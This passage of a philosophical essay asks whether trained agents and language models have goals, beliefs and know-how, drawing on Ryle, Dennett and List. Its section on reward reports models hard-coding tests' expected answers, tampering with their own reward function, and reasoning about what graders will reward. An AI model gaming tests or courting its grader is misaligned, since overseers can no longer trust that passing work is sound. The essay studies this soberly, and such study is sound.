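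Abel and Ho borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from the study of language. The syntax of a goal is its form and the rules for combining it with others, and its semantics is what it means. In reinforcement learning, they treat rewards as syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because its meaning depends on how the whole set of rewards ranks ways of behaving. In the original CoinRun levels, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the far end favoured the same behaviour, so in Abel and Ho's terms they had the same meaning. Their meanings differed only in the new levels.

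Some meanings have no expression in this syntax. Imagine a robot that passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its owner will accept any policy that turns the same way both times. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and c and d those in the second. The acceptable policies earn a + c and b + d, and the others earn a + d and b + c. Both of the first pair would have to exceed both of the second, but

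(a + c) + (b + d) = (a + d) + (b + c)

so no choice of rewards will do. A reward that could depend on the robot's earlier turn would solve the problem. Abel and Ho cite a general theorem to the same effect. A designer could therefore want something quite simple that no reward of this kind can express, even before asking what the network will learn.

The states inside the three networks have some of the properties that Abel and Ho describe. The mouse finds a way to the edited cheese position, so that position combines with the maze network's information about walls. The Sokoban agent's plans also combine with new information, since they adapt when walls appear or disappear. But changing a plan directly, as Bush and colleagues did, is more like changing the rat's route than changing what it wants. The language model is the strongest candidate for having a goal that combines with others, because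 it could add "fetch the key" to "reach the square". The instructions gave that goal its syntax, and the experiments don't show what form the goal took inside the model.

### Goals that no feature stands for

Researchers often look inside language models for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Arabic text. If every concept had its own feature, a complete list of features might reveal any dangerous goal. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, who works on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind, argues against relying on that assumption. Drawing on Dennett's idea of tacit representation, he accepts that networks represent many things as features but doubts that they represent everything this way.

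One of Smith's examples is the chess program AlphaZero, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because a search of many positions favoured it, the reasons for the choice may not be stored anywhere. This makes AlphaZero a good example of tacit reasons. It is a weaker example of a tacit goal, because it also contains a network that estimates how promising each position is, and so represents how well the program is doing.

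The CoinRun agent is a better example for Smith's purpose. A catalogue of its features might include enemies, walls and coins without including the right-hand end of the level as a place to reach. The tendency to go right could lie in how all these features affect its moves. The maze network also tended to go toward the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues could strengthen this tendency by adding a pattern of activations, but subtracting the same pattern did not weaken it. This does not show that no corner feature exists, but a search for a single removable one would have failed.

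In a later review of his own essay, Smith says he should have been more confident and that researchers have largely moved away from the view he criticised. He now puts more weight on a regress like Ryle's. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how that feature works still needs to be explained. At some point the explanation has to describe what the network does, not just what it represents.

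Searching for features can still help researchers find particular goals. If they find a feature for deceiving users and show that it changes behaviour, they have learned something important. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the goal is absent, because the goal might be tacit. Researchers would also have to test behaviour in varied situations, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

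### Models that reason about their reward

Language models also differ from the CoinRun agent in that they have usually learned what rewards and graders are from text before reinforcement learning begins. Reward could therefore become a goal if training strengthened reasoning about how to obtain it. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* accepts this possibility but distinguishes it from the common observation that models find unintended solutions. A model that writes a test's expected answers into its program is cheating at the task, but it need not care about its reward. In one experiment, Anthropic gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

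A commenter doubted that this distinction is natural, and one case falls in between. A model might leave the reward function alone but choose its answers to get a high score from whatever grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls such a model a reward-seeker. It reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting.

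A model that mentions a grader is not necessarily seeking its approval, since it might treat a good score as a sign that it has done the task well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore propose giving models contrasting beliefs about what the grader approves of, a method similar to outcome devaluation. If a model is pursuing the grader's approval, changing this belief should change its behaviour, even if the user's request stays the same.

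Ascribing beliefs to these models can be difficult too. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, a model's reasoning about its situation was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. A model could also correctly recognise that it was in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obedience to dangerous instructions. As with Dennett's lemonade seller, there may be no single sentence that states exactly what such a model believes.

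### Whether such models are agents

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends ascribing beliefs and desires to at least some AI systems. He treats a system's predictability from the intentional stance as evidence that it is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. Dennett, by contrast, thinks this predictability is what makes something an agent. For List, if people cannot explain a system's behaviour well without mentioning its beliefs and goals, that is a reason to think it really has them.

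Critics have described language models as "stochastic parrots", which produce likely sequences of words without believing anything. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate beliefs might be useful for predicting words, so training could produce them as a by-product. For example, a program that predicts the moves in chess games would do better if it kept track of the board. This answers the claim that word prediction rules out belief, but it doesn't show that any particular model has beliefs. List agrees that whether one does is largely an empirical question.

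Other critics grant AI only some forms of agency. Luciano Floridi regards current AI as a new kind of agency without humanlike intelligence. Earlier, he and Sanders had argued that something can be an agent without mental states or free will. Searle would presumably call the language model's goal as-if intentionality, and Jaeger and colleagues would object that the model has no needs of its own. List argues against those who call AI merely mechanical that a person is also a physical system, and that describing her neurons does not make it wrong to describe her choices.

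That reply is convincing, but List's definition of desire creates a problem for his test. He defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or as a ranking of such states. A desire to go right easily explains the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but nobody has shown that the agent represents that target. If its goal is tacit, the intentional stance works even though the agent has no desire in List's sense. He could widen the definition to include tacit goals, or accept that good predictions are weaker evidence of desires than he suggests.

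List also requires an agent with free will to control its actions, which means that its mental states must affect what it does. Without the relevant mental state, the action would not occur, and with that state in similar circumstances, it would. The Sokoban agent's plans come close to meeting this requirement, because editing a plan usually changed the route. The language model's decoded map does not yet meet it. The requirement is useful even to someone with no interest in free will, because testing it takes an experiment and not just a successful description.

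### Whether they know how

A language model can recite good advice and fail to follow it, like Ryle's stupid chess player. In the experiment by Everitt and colleagues, one model wrote that it should measure its blocks repeatedly and then did not. On the intellectualist account, it may have known a way to choose the right blocks, if it knew anything at all. On Ryle's account, its failure to use the advice counts as evidence against its knowing how to choose them. One lapse doesn't settle the question, since people who know how to do something are also sometimes careless.

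The Sokoban agent is the reverse case. It cannot describe its method, but its plans guide its moves and contain information about how to solve a puzzle. Stanley and Williamson do not require people to be able to describe what they know how to do, so this inability does not rule out know-how on their view. An intellectualist would still have to decide whether the agent's plans are knowledge of facts or only states that control movement. The same question arises about the skills of H.M., the patient who learned to trace a star in a mirror.

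On Elzinga's account, knowledge-how requires self-regulation. The networks improved through trial and error, but a separate program scored the results and changed the weights. That may be closer to being "well-regulated", in Ryle's phrase, than to regulating oneself. Once trained, the maze network cannot learn from going to the wrong corner, so by Elzinga's standard it lacks knowledge-how even in the mazes where it finds the cheese.

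When a step fails, a running language model can read the result, explain the mistake and try something else. This looks like self-regulation, but the model's weights stay the same, and without saved notes the lesson is lost when the conversation ends. H.M. had the opposite problem, because he kept the skill he had practised but forgot practising it. The model's corrections do not qualify as self-regulation if that requires changing a lasting ability. But if adjusting to errors during a task is enough, the model can sometimes know how to do the task, whether or not researchers ever find an internal state that represents the goal.
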